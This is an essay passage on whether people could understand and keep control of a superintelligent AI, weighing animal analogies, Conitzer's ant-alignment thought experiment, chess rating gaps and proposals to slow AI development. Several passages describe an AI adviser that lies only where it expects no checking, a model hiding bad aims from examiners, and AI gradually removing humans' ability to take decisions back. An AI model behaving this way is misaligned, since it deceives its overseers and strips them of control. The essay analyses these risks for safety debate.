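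People may also have to judge an AI by its conduct because it gives no explanation. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If this continues, people supervising an AI could be in the position of the Go professionals of 2016, who saw every move AlphaGo made but learned little until they could see the reasoning behind such moves.

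## What comparisons with simpler creatures show

The AI systems that beat grandmasters and prove theorems may be only a little better than the best people, so they are weak evidence about minds far ahead of everyone. Because nobody has met such a mind, writers turn to animals and suggest that a superintelligence would be to people as people are to goldfish, chimpanzees or ants. These comparisons sound alike, but people use them to argue for quite different things.

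| Comparison | What people use it to argue | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish watching people | People could not understand a superintelligence | A gap in understanding as wide as the one between goldfish and people |
| Wild animals facing Stone Age hunters | Change could outrun people's ability to adapt | An AI that learns far faster than people respond |
| Gorillas or chimpanzees living among people | People could lose control of their future | Power that comes from intelligence |
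| Ants in a valley that people flood | A superintelligence could kill people without meaning them any harm | Aims that leave people out, and a use for what people live on |
| Ants giving people orders | People could not frame good instructions even for an obedient superintelligence | Options that human concepts don't cover |

Vinge compared people to flatworms as well as goldfish. Reason magazine quotes him as saying that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Hanson answered the goldfish comparison by saying that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, and this answer works at least as well for flatworms.

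The example of Palaeolithic hunters comes from a 2008 interview with Vinge, which *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after his death. Vinge found a takeoff of about a hundred hours frightening but imaginable, though most of his friends thought it was unbelievable. He could imagine it because something similar had happened to animals when humans arrived. These humans could learn a new way of hunting within a lifetime, so their prey had no time to evolve a defence. The example illustrates his 1993 argument about natural selection.

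This fairly illustrates how a fast learner can overwhelm a slow one. It doesn't support a timescale of a hundred hours, since the hunters took thousands of years to spread around the world. Vinge's example for a timescale that short was the Slammer computer worm, which he recalled had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in about 20 minutes. But Slammer only copied itself and didn't have to invent anything.

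Vinge also mentioned that people, unlike these animals, might improve their own minds along the way if the transition took years. Whether unimproved humans could understand the result would then no longer matter. Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find it quite clear what was going on. In a takeoff of a hundred hours, however, people wouldn't have time to improve themselves.

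### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the term "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have, in Russell's words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the passage.

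Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) gives the reasoning without the comparison to gorillas. Humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so if they build machines with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves. By power, Russell means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Vinge (1993) similarly wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

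The gorilla problem hardly depends on gorillas failing to understand humans. A gorilla may understand that a man with a gun is dangerous and still be unable to do much about him. So the claim that humans could understand a superintelligence doesn't by itself answer the gorilla problem.

A more promising objection is to the claim that intelligence gives humans their power. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, however clever they were. Transpolitica lists technology, strength of numbers and cunning as the ways people control physically stronger animals. Only cunning belongs to a single mind. Technology and numbers depend on a society that has been accumulating tools and food for thousands of years, and a newly built AI would start without a society of its own. But it might soon have one, because an AI can run as many copies of itself as there are chips for and can learn to use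 human technology by reading about it.

Even if the comparison holds, it is a comparison with a species that is still alive. Gorillas are disempowered, and whether they survive depends on what people want. Mountain gorillas now number a little over a thousand, considerably more than in the 1980s, mostly because people decided to protect them. Other gorillas have declined because people wanted timber, farmland or meat. The gorilla problem is therefore good support for the claim that people's future might come to depend on an AI's aims, but it gives no reason to expect those aims to be bad. (How often species go extinct is a separate matter, and it might supply a starting probability for human survival.)

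### An anthill in the valley

The physicist Stephen Hawking used the best-known comparison with ants to warn about an AI that is extremely good at achieving goals that aren't ours. He made it in answers to questions from the public, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley that the project will flood, Hawking said, "too bad for the ants".

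The comparison with ants shows that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. The point doesn't depend on ants being stupid. Governments have flooded many valleys with villages in them, and they usually moved the villagers first because somebody cared what happened to them or because the villagers could make trouble.

Builders sometimes move ants rather than destroy their nests. In Germany, where the law protects red wood ants, they have specialists relocate the nests before clearing a site. Few Germans care much about ants, but moving a nest is cheap enough that a little concern is sufficient. The comparison therefore supports pessimism only if an AI would care about people even less than Germans care about ants, or if sparing people would require it to give up a great deal.

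Dam builders also want only a few valleys. People have built tens of thousands of large dams, and there are still an estimated 20 quadrillion ants. An AI that wanted every valley would be much worse for humans. Hawking thought something like this was likely. He said a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but an extremely intelligent one would probably try to survive and acquire more resources, since both help with almost any goal. He credited this argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Hawking's warning depends mostly on this argument, because the anthill only illustrates what would happen if it were right.

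### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests. He assumes that the humans really do want to serve the ants, and he asks what success would look like rather than how the ants achieved it. By alignment he means that the humans do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, not what humans think would be good for ants. He also rules out upgrading the ants' brains. The chapter presents seven short "memoirs" by ant-serving humans, each with a different kind of alignment.

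In the first, a man is building a bridge for his colony when he hears a cry. He grabs his spear, runs over and helps kill an anteater. Later the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because they care only about the jobs that ants understand. They keep doing those jobs well while the colonies collapse.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them. The farms cover a significant fraction of the land, and the humans drop each anteater beside a colony so that they can spear it immediately. They are sad when some anteaters eat a lot of ants first, but on average the arrangement makes the humans very satisfied.

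People have done much the same thing to each other. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and some residents began breeding rats. The officials could understand the trick once they discovered it, but Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm or understood one if somebody had tried to explain it afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about misspecified goals, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, where the reader sees the disaster coming. He suggests that with a real superintelligence, people might never know what had happened to them.

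The next three memoirs describe ways to prevent anteater farms, and each has a cost when a fungus strikes the colonies:

- Humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they still act only as before. They identify the fungus and do nothing about it.
- Humans may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food and predators are, but explaining infectious disease proves impossible.
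- Humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, which isn't enough, and they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal.

Conitzer compares the information-only arrangement with "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that answers questions and doesn't act. Humans would have an easier time with such an AI than the ants do, since they can ask about things they don't yet understand, but they would still get no benefit from an answer they couldn't follow.

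In the sixth memoir, the ants' way of life is sacred, and humans may do anything that doesn't disturb it. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. They work on stopping meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and on moving the Earth as the sun ages. The ants stay on Earth in unchanged anthills and have no idea what a planet is. Conitzer worries about putting a whole universe in the service of one species. He also wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets themselves, even if it meant slightly different anthills.

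The last memoir is by an engineer who works on spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The Council has since moved on to quantum mechanics. Conitzer doubts that its questions have answers, because an ant that could understand them would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised pleasure minus pain, it would be following human ideas about what is good for ants.

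Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. Humans who use only ant concepts leave most of their ability unused, while humans with more freedom can harm the ants in pursuing a goal framed in those concepts. The humans can avoid both problems only by deciding for themselves what the ants would want, but then the ants lose much of the control that alignment was supposed to provide.

Some of these failures are much worse for human survival than others, though. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if there had been no humans. In the fungus stories, the humans fail to prevent a disaster that would have happened anyway. The sixth memoir is close to the best possible outcome if only the species' survival matters. Conitzer allows that people might settle for some of these futures, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

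People can also give instructions that ants can't because people, unlike ants, have a concept of dangers they don't understand. They can ask an AI to protect them from dangers nobody has thought of, to explain what it can and to leave alone whatever it can't explain. This doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to interpret the request when it covers things people can't imagine, much as the Council does, but people would start nearer the seventh memoir than the first.

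### The milder kinds of AI

Many researchers work on the approaches that fail in the memoirs, and Conitzer doesn't think they are being foolish. He suspects they have a less extreme AI in mind, and describes five kinds of AI to which the comparison with ants would apply badly or not at all.

AI might become smarter than people at everything but not by very much. It might understand every subject as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. The mathematicians who learned the Unique Games proof with an AI's assistance were in roughly this position. Conitzer doubts that AI will stop there, because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they were already near the limit of intelligence. He also thinks quantum physics may be at the edge of what humans can comprehend,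 since after a century they still have little intuitive feel for it. The quantum example is rather weak evidence, because physicists without that feel still use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions.

An AI might instead be vastly better than people at a few things and worse at others. It might design and release an organism that kills everyone, even if it couldn't develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for a year. Conitzer finds this more realistic than an AI that stops just above human level. He also considers an AI that only imitates people, without much understanding, but so well and so fast that it becomes a threat.

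Another possibility is an AI that isn't superintelligent but can build one that is. It would know almost as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence, though it might be some help. Today's leading systems, which already do part of the work of AI research, are closer to this description than to the humans in the memoirs. Finally, an AI might understand the physical world far better than people do but have no idea what it is like to be a person. The ant comparison fits this case poorly, because the humans in it have experiences of their own.

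Several of these systems could be deadly, and people might have to deal with them before any superintelligence exists. A method that wouldn't help ants control humans could still be good enough to keep an imitator or a savant under control. So Conitzer's argument doesn't make current alignment research pointless, as he says himself.

Conitzer suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that nobody could do it really well without solving all the other problems of philosophy too. One of those problems is whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover and act on them, which would make it safer to leave decisions to it, though perhaps not safer for humans. Conitzer asks whether people would accept its conclusion if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out in favour of a society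 of lizards. He takes some comfort from computer science, where people regularly find good enough solutions to problems that they can't solve perfectly.

### Steps that happen only once

The comparison with chimpanzees is more flattering to humans than the one with ants, and it has influenced predictions more. Yudkowsky used the difference between chimpanzee and human brains as evidence that improving a mind can bring enormous gains. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks the comparison is misleading. Chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory. He argues that humans are so far ahead overall because they took two steps from nothing to something, which nobody can repeat.

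One step was symbolic language. No chimpanzee has any physics, whereas educated people can predict the positions of the planets years ahead. A better mind could make those predictions slightly more accurate, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some. Nor could it repeat that step in biology, where people have already discovered evolution. The other step was technology that accumulates. Many animals use sticks and stones, but only humans build on their ancestors' inventions. Humans now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year. A superintelligence might harvest far more, but Vinding regards that as a difference of quantity.

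Vinding also thinks brains get too much of the credit for human success. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics if somebody had taught them. They lacked the culture and knowledge that people built up over thousands of years by exchanging ideas, writing books and making better instruments. If that is how humans got ahead, improving one machine's "brain" shouldn't be expected to have a comparable effect by itself. Vinding concludes that a sudden takeoff by a single AI is unlikely.

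His argument is strongest against the goldfish comparison, where it closely resembles Hanson's. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a whole solar system turned into one computer. Naam points out that physics limits how much it could compute, that messages between such computers would take time to travel from star to star, and that game theory describes how programs inside one might compete. Chimpanzees can't analyze human politics in any similar way. But people who knew all this about the computer might still not know what it would do with them.

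The claim that the steps can't recur is harder to assess. Before language existed, nobody could have identified it as the next step. If another such step lies ahead, people would probably struggle to foresee it, but that isn't evidence that one exists.

The point about culture is correct but incomplete, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn physics either. A change in the brain had to come first, and it may have mattered mainly because it let culture start accumulating. AI already has access to most of what humans have written down. If thousands of copies can share what each learns, their own culture might accumulate much faster than human culture did. Vinding's history is a reason to doubt that one brilliant machine would take over alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large population of them would.

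A group also doesn't need a zero-to-one advantage to take power from another. The Inca had language, engineering and an empire of perhaps ten million people when fewer than two hundred Spaniards captured their emperor in 1532. The Inca then lost their empire to an opponent whose advantages were all matters of degree or luck. The Spaniards had steel, horses and firearms, they arrived in the aftermath of a civil war, and smallpox and local allies helped them greatly.

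### How far above a champion

People who compare AI with chimpanzees often imagine a scale of intelligence. In the version Vinding describes, a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, a village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100, while a future AI might score many hundreds of points more. Human abilities span a narrow range on this scale, and Vinding uses chess to test whether the range is really that narrow.

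Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player is rated D points below an opponent, the share of the points the player should expect is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A beginner's chess rating starts at around 300. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. Carlsen would therefore be about 700 rating points below a perfect player, and by the rating formula he would score 1.7 percent of the points in a match between them. A beginner is about 2,500 rating points below Carlsen and could expect to score one point in roughly 1.8 million games against him, if the formula still works over such a large gap. The gap below Carlsen is therefore larger than the gap above him, whereas on the scale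 with Einstein at 100, the gap above should be larger.

Computers also took a long time to cross the human range at chess. They first beat novices in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

The ceiling of 3600 now looks too low. CCRL (2026), a group that rates chess programs by playing them against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 for fast games in May 2026. In September, it rated Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random, a chess variant with a shuffled starting position. These ratings aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's, because the programs earned them against other programs and the scale may have drifted from the human one. The Fischer Random list also has its own separate scale.

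Taken at face value, a rating of 3792 is 910 points above Carlsen's, which would reduce his expected score to about half a percent. Even a rating of 4101 is only about 1,200 points above his, less than half the distance from beginner to champion. So Vinding's ceiling was probably wrong, but his conclusion that the gap between beginner and champion is the larger one still holds.

Chess may be an unusually favorable example, though. It has a ceiling because a player can't do better than win, and a good enough opponent can sometimes force a draw even against perfect play. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for designing medicines, persuading people or planning a war, or whether those activities have one that matters. In arithmetic, the human range is very narrow compared with the gap between people and machines. The fastest human calculators may be a hundred times faster than most people, while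 a cheap phone is billions of times faster than any human. Vinding accepts that chess doesn't represent every ability, and choosing a different ability could lead to almost any conclusion.

The four decades are also a poor guide to takeoff speed, because they measure how long people needed to find the methods and build the computers. In 2017 AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to beat the best existing program after a few hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

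For the gorilla problem, the size of the gap matters less than the result. A chess champion facing a program rated 700 points higher would lose almost every game, even though 700 looks modest beside 2,500 and he could often see where he went wrong by studying the games afterwards. A head start might save him, since even the best program loses if it begins with too few pieces. People would have such a head start over a new AI because they own the factories, power stations and weapons, whereas gorillas never had anything similar over the first humans.

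### Strange intelligence

Some critics reject the scale altogether. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most of what people find easy. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also questions the assumption that the limit of intelligence is as far above humans as humans are above ants, since humans might already be at the limit. Conitzer's remark about how recently humans appeared is a reasonable answer to that.

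*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), makes a more careful case against a single scale. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally sensible one might give it a very different score. Human intelligence looks general mostly because people judge it by the tasks and environments that suit them. Judging a machine outside the setting it was built for may be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they do underwater.

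Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" if it thinks as people do and "strange" if it doesn't. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, but even an octopus evolved with a body and the need to find food and a mate. AI did not, so they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program gives it a completely wrong label. In a 2019 study, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. This counts against critics' claim that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't intelligent.

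If this is right, we can't conclude from a silly mistake that an AI is harmless, or from a brilliant result that it can do everything. It also means that people might fail to understand an AI because it is unlike them, even if it isn't far "above" them in any sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the stranger an intelligence is, the easier it is for people to miss what it is doing. The goldfish is a bad model for this kind of incomprehension, and the octopus may be a better one.

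The gorilla problem remains even if we reject the ladder. Russell also rejects the ladder, and thinks there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, because its abilities vary so much. He still expects people to have trouble keeping power. One mind can be better than another at everything that matters in a conflict, even if there is no overall score for intelligence. Other abilities may not matter. Bats navigate in the dark far better than people do, but this gives them no power over people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep some weaknesses, perhaps permanently. Whether that would help people depends on which weaknesses they are. An AI that was bad at folding laundry could still threaten human power if it was good at science, strategy and persuasion.

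### No animal designed people

All these comparisons leave out the most important difference, which is that people are building AI. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) points out that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans by chance, whereas people wouldn't be creating their successor by accident. People can try to choose an AI's goals, test early versions and delay the project, none of which apes could do with humans.

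Human aims came from natural selection, which favoured ancestors who competed successfully for food, territory and mates. An AI needn't have any of those drives. It also learns largely from human writing, so it starts with detailed knowledge of what people care about. Humans had no such knowledge of gorillas until a few people observed them in the forest.

Conitzer mentions this difference but sets it aside, which is fair because he asks what good alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. The difference matters a great deal for the comparisons with gorillas and the flooded anthill, because they begin with humans who already have their own aims, whereas the builders of an AI have at least some influence over its aims.

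Influence over an AI's aims may not be enough. Russell argues that the danger comes from the objectives people themselves give the machine, because they are unlikely to specify everything they care about and a very capable machine will pursue what they did specify. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third wish is always to undo the first two.

Gorillas also have advantages in dealing with humans that humans would lack in dealing with an AI. People and gorillas share almost 98 percent of their genes. They breathe the same air and need many of the same things, so when humans look after the climate or a forest for their own benefit, gorillas get some of the benefit too. People also find it easy to sympathise with an animal that has a face and hands like theirs. An AI needs neither air nor forests, and it would care about people only if somebody had built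 that concern into it.

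## Whether people could steer what they do not understand

Unlike gorillas, which had no say over what humans came to want, people will have at least some say over what an AI wants. The third step of the pessimistic argument is that people cannot influence a takeoff if they cannot understand it. If that is right, they might lose this say. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, made a cautious version of this inference in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes their warning that, even if people build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

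People often control things they don't understand. Anaesthetists have put patients to sleep since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs work. Anaesthetists know what a given dose will do because their predecessors tried many doses on many patients, some of whom died. To steer something, people need to know roughly what their actions will do, and they can learn that by trial and error as well as from theory. But trial and error might not work for long in a takeoff, because what people learned by adjusting last year's AI might not hold for this year's, and they might not get to try again after a bad enough mistake.

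### Influence without foresight

A person influences an event if acting differently would have changed it. To steer it, she also has to know which of her actions leads to the result she wants. A hiker who kicks a stone loose above a snowfield may well influence an avalanche, but she probably can't steer it. The people who start Vinge's avalanche can choose how it begins, but they may not know which beginning leads to the result they want.

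Bostrom objected in 1998 that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to prepare. His objection concerns attempts to steer superintelligence, but it also applies to people who want to prevent it. They must either expect it to turn out badly, which is a prediction, or prefer the world they know to one they cannot predict at all.

Hardly anyone believes in unpredictability that strong, and Vinge himself retreated from it. If people can't follow an AI's individual moves but can partly predict where its aims would lead, some nudges are better than others, and people have a reason to look for the better ones before takeoff.

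Early choices can matter a lot even when nobody foresees how. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the internet, which still depends on protocols engineers designed in the 1970s and on Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. These decisions greatly influenced social media, though the people who made them could hardly have been steering it.

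### Choosing aims and conditions in advance

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young craftsmen, spend part of it on public works after a century, and let the rest grow for another hundred years. By 1990 the two funds held several million dollars, and some of Boston's money had paid for a technical college. Franklin could not follow any of this or correct mistakes, but he still got much of what he wanted because the trustees broadly accepted his aims and the courts could hold them to his terms.

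People who set an AI's aims before a takeoff would be in a similar position, except that they might have no court to enforce their terms. The AI and its successors would have to keep to those aims on their own. If each redesign had a 5 percent chance of spoiling the aims, the chance of them remaining intact after ten redesigns would be only about 60 percent.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to keep its most fundamental values. An AI with a goal has a reason to give its successor the same goal, which should make errors rarer than they would be with blind copying. But an AI with bad goals has the same reason to preserve them, and any AI may find it as hard as people do to align a successor much more capable than itself.

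People disagree about how well humans can choose an AI's aims. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

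It is hard to deny that careful work changes the odds, but the claim that it can make the risk very small is much stronger, because that requires a way of aligning superintelligence that people can trust before they have seen a superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of having such a method with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

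### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if people could align a superintelligence, many important decisions would come too early and too fast to wait for its help. In their 2025 paper, they argue against the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and loses control for good, or succeeds and lets AI solve everything else.

They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require total research effort, human and AI together, to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Human effort grows only about 4 percent a year. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, it grows fivefold a year for ten years. That multiplies it by about ten million. Allowing for diminishing returns, they estimate that this would produce more than three hundred years of progress at recent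 rates.

The model treats research as pure thinking, so the paper adds an allowance for experiments and equipment. Even if these made the requirement more than ten times larger, the conservative scenario would still exceed it about a thousandfold. The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The size of the allowance is mostly a guess, though, and fields that depend on experiments might speed up far less. But the argument doesn't depend on every field speeding up, because very fast progress in software, mathematics and simulation could raise plenty of difficult decisions even if drug trials took as long as ever.

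They accept that aligned superintelligence could deal with some of these decisions. But some dangers might arrive before it does, such as a new biological weapon designed with the help of a weaker AI. Some solutions are also possible only before superintelligence arrives. Their examples are agreements to share power after AI matches people at most intellectual work, and reforms of slow-moving institutions. Rivals might agree to share power while each fears losing, but one that has already won has much less reason to agree.

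Space is a less familiar case. A country that reached the resources of the solar system first could turn a temporary lead in technology into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. If a treaty already forbade this, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. By the same reasoning, a decision can wait if it comes up only after trustworthy AI help exists and nothing earlier will settle it. Countries might have to agree on the treaty now, but they could leave the details of asteroid mining until later.

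One objection is that much of this assumes alignment is achievable. A treaty about asteroids is useless if an AI overpowers the governments that signed it. Somebody who gives alignment a 10 percent chance of success should probably put most of their effort into raising that chance, because most of the other preparations would help only in that 10 percent of cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI takeover among the challenges, and some of their proposals would help with it too. For example, they want the people who control AI development to be competent and accountable, and such people would be more likely to delay a system that looked dangerous.

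### Advisers people cannot check

The owner of an apartment block can control the building without understanding much about concrete. She usually can't check a structural engineer's calculations, but she can still decide sensibly whether to close a balcony on his advice, because she knows roughly what he wants, which is to earn his fee and keep his licence. A second engineer could catch a mistake, and a court could make the first one pay for it. If she stops trusting him, she can hire somebody else.

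AI advisers might let people keep control of a takeoff in much the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that these advisers could predict the effects of policies, detect manipulative arguments (including those of other AIs) and help rivals reach agreements. An adviser could earn trust by making forecasts and giving answers to hard questions that people could check later. They suggest that people might then trust the adviser's answers to questions where checking is difficult.

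This is hard to extend to an AI adviser because people don't know its aims. Suppose an AI has answered a thousand checkable questions correctly. An honest adviser would have done that, but so would a dishonest one that could tell which answers people would check and planned to lie only in the others. The record is excellent evidence that the AI is competent, but it hardly helps people tell whether it is honest. The engineer could also lie, but he would have to keep fooling other engineers, who know as much as he does, and he could go to prison if the balcony fell.

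A second opinion from another AI is also less useful, because two copies of the same model may share the same hidden fault, and so may two models trained on similar data. People can dismiss an AI adviser only if they can manage without it, which gets harder as the world becomes more complicated and their rivals keep using theirs.

People have some ways to check an AI they do not understand. They can ask it questions whose answers they secretly know, or have a weaker AI that they understand better check its work. They can also ask for advice in a form that is easy to verify, as mathematicians do when they run an AI's proof through the proof checker Lean. These methods work better for narrow technical questions than for broad ones such as "Is it safe to build the next model?", where the answer depends on many judgements and people might find out too late that it was wrong.

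Good advice can also change minds for the better. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But an AI that can correct false beliefs might also be able to instill them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know how persuasive AI can be may stop listening to it even when it is right.

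Even with perfectly honest advisers, decisions would take as long as people need to read the advice and meet about it. An official who gets a hundred excellent recommendations a day will be tempted to approve them all unread, and eventually someone may propose leaving him out of the process. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Kulveit, Douglas and others on how people might voluntarily hand over influence, a little at a time, until they had very little left. Each step could be sensible on its own because the AI would make the better decision.

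This amounts to disempowerment if people could not take the decisions back. A landlord who always follows her agent's advice is still in charge if she can dismiss him. But people would have lost control if they had forgotten how to run a power grid, or if their AI would not let them try, even if they had liked every decision so far. Like Conitzer's ants, they might also never be able to say what was wrong with the advice.

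### Slowing a takeoff down

If people can't keep up with AI, they could also try to slow it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers warn that AI progress may speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world currently has no good way to slow all the leading developers together, and each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They don't yet ask for a slowdown itself.

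That autumn, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

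The growth model shows why a short wait might have a large effect. Let w be the length of the wait. AI researchers at any moment are then only as good as the software was w earlier, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = c · S(t)^(1−β) · S(t−w)^λ

Without a wait, the worked example at r = 2 gave a thousandfold gain in six months, with the last five doublings taking less than six days. If the laboratory can use its first AI researchers immediately but must hold back each later improvement for three months, the same gain takes about twenty months. The last five doublings then take more than four months, because a new version can no longer help build its successor within hours. The wait therefore helps most in the takeoffs that people would find hardest to follow.

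This assumes that the rule covers every improvement and that everybody obeys it. Lifland also assumes that it covers every improvement, which he calls generous, but his more detailed model gives a smaller effect. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They are probably smaller partly because they measure delay to fairly early milestones, when people and older models can still do much of the research. Lifland likes the idea of a wait but wants a longer one.

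In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This limit addresses incomprehension more directly than a limit on how fast AI improves, since even an AI that improves slowly will eventually leave people behind. It would also be harder to enforce, because somebody would have to measure the gap in capability.

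### Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough

METR's examination of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If an outside group needed as long to examine a new model, it would finish on day 77. A 60-day wait would already be over, and a 90-day wait would have 13 days left. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than half that time, but it was responding to an emergency that everybody could see.

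Some problems would take longer to find. Attackers had used the flaw in cPanel for 64 days before anyone noticed, and a model with bad aims might be hiding those aims. OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4, which was far less capable than today's models. Those seven months are longer than the delay Lifland expects from the rule, even at the later of his two milestones.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is about right for an outside examination and a quick decision, if the examiners have full access from the first day and the government already knows how it would respond to bad news. It is far too short for writing a law like the EU's AI Act. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the initial length. With that power, people only have to find a reason for concern within the first 60 days and can take longer to decide how to respond.

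By itself, however, the waiting rule would only stop a company from using the new model to build its successor. The company could still use the model for other work during the wait, and a model that was able and willing to break into other computers could do so on the first day.

Anthropic has started with something more modest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Volunteers who maintain PHP projects might ask for that long to first look at a reported bug. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei called this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that it delays dangerous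 capabilities by only two or three days because other research at the company continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### Who would obey the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had said in September that the companies were free to slow down on their own and that product liability should discipline them, rather than government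 approval.

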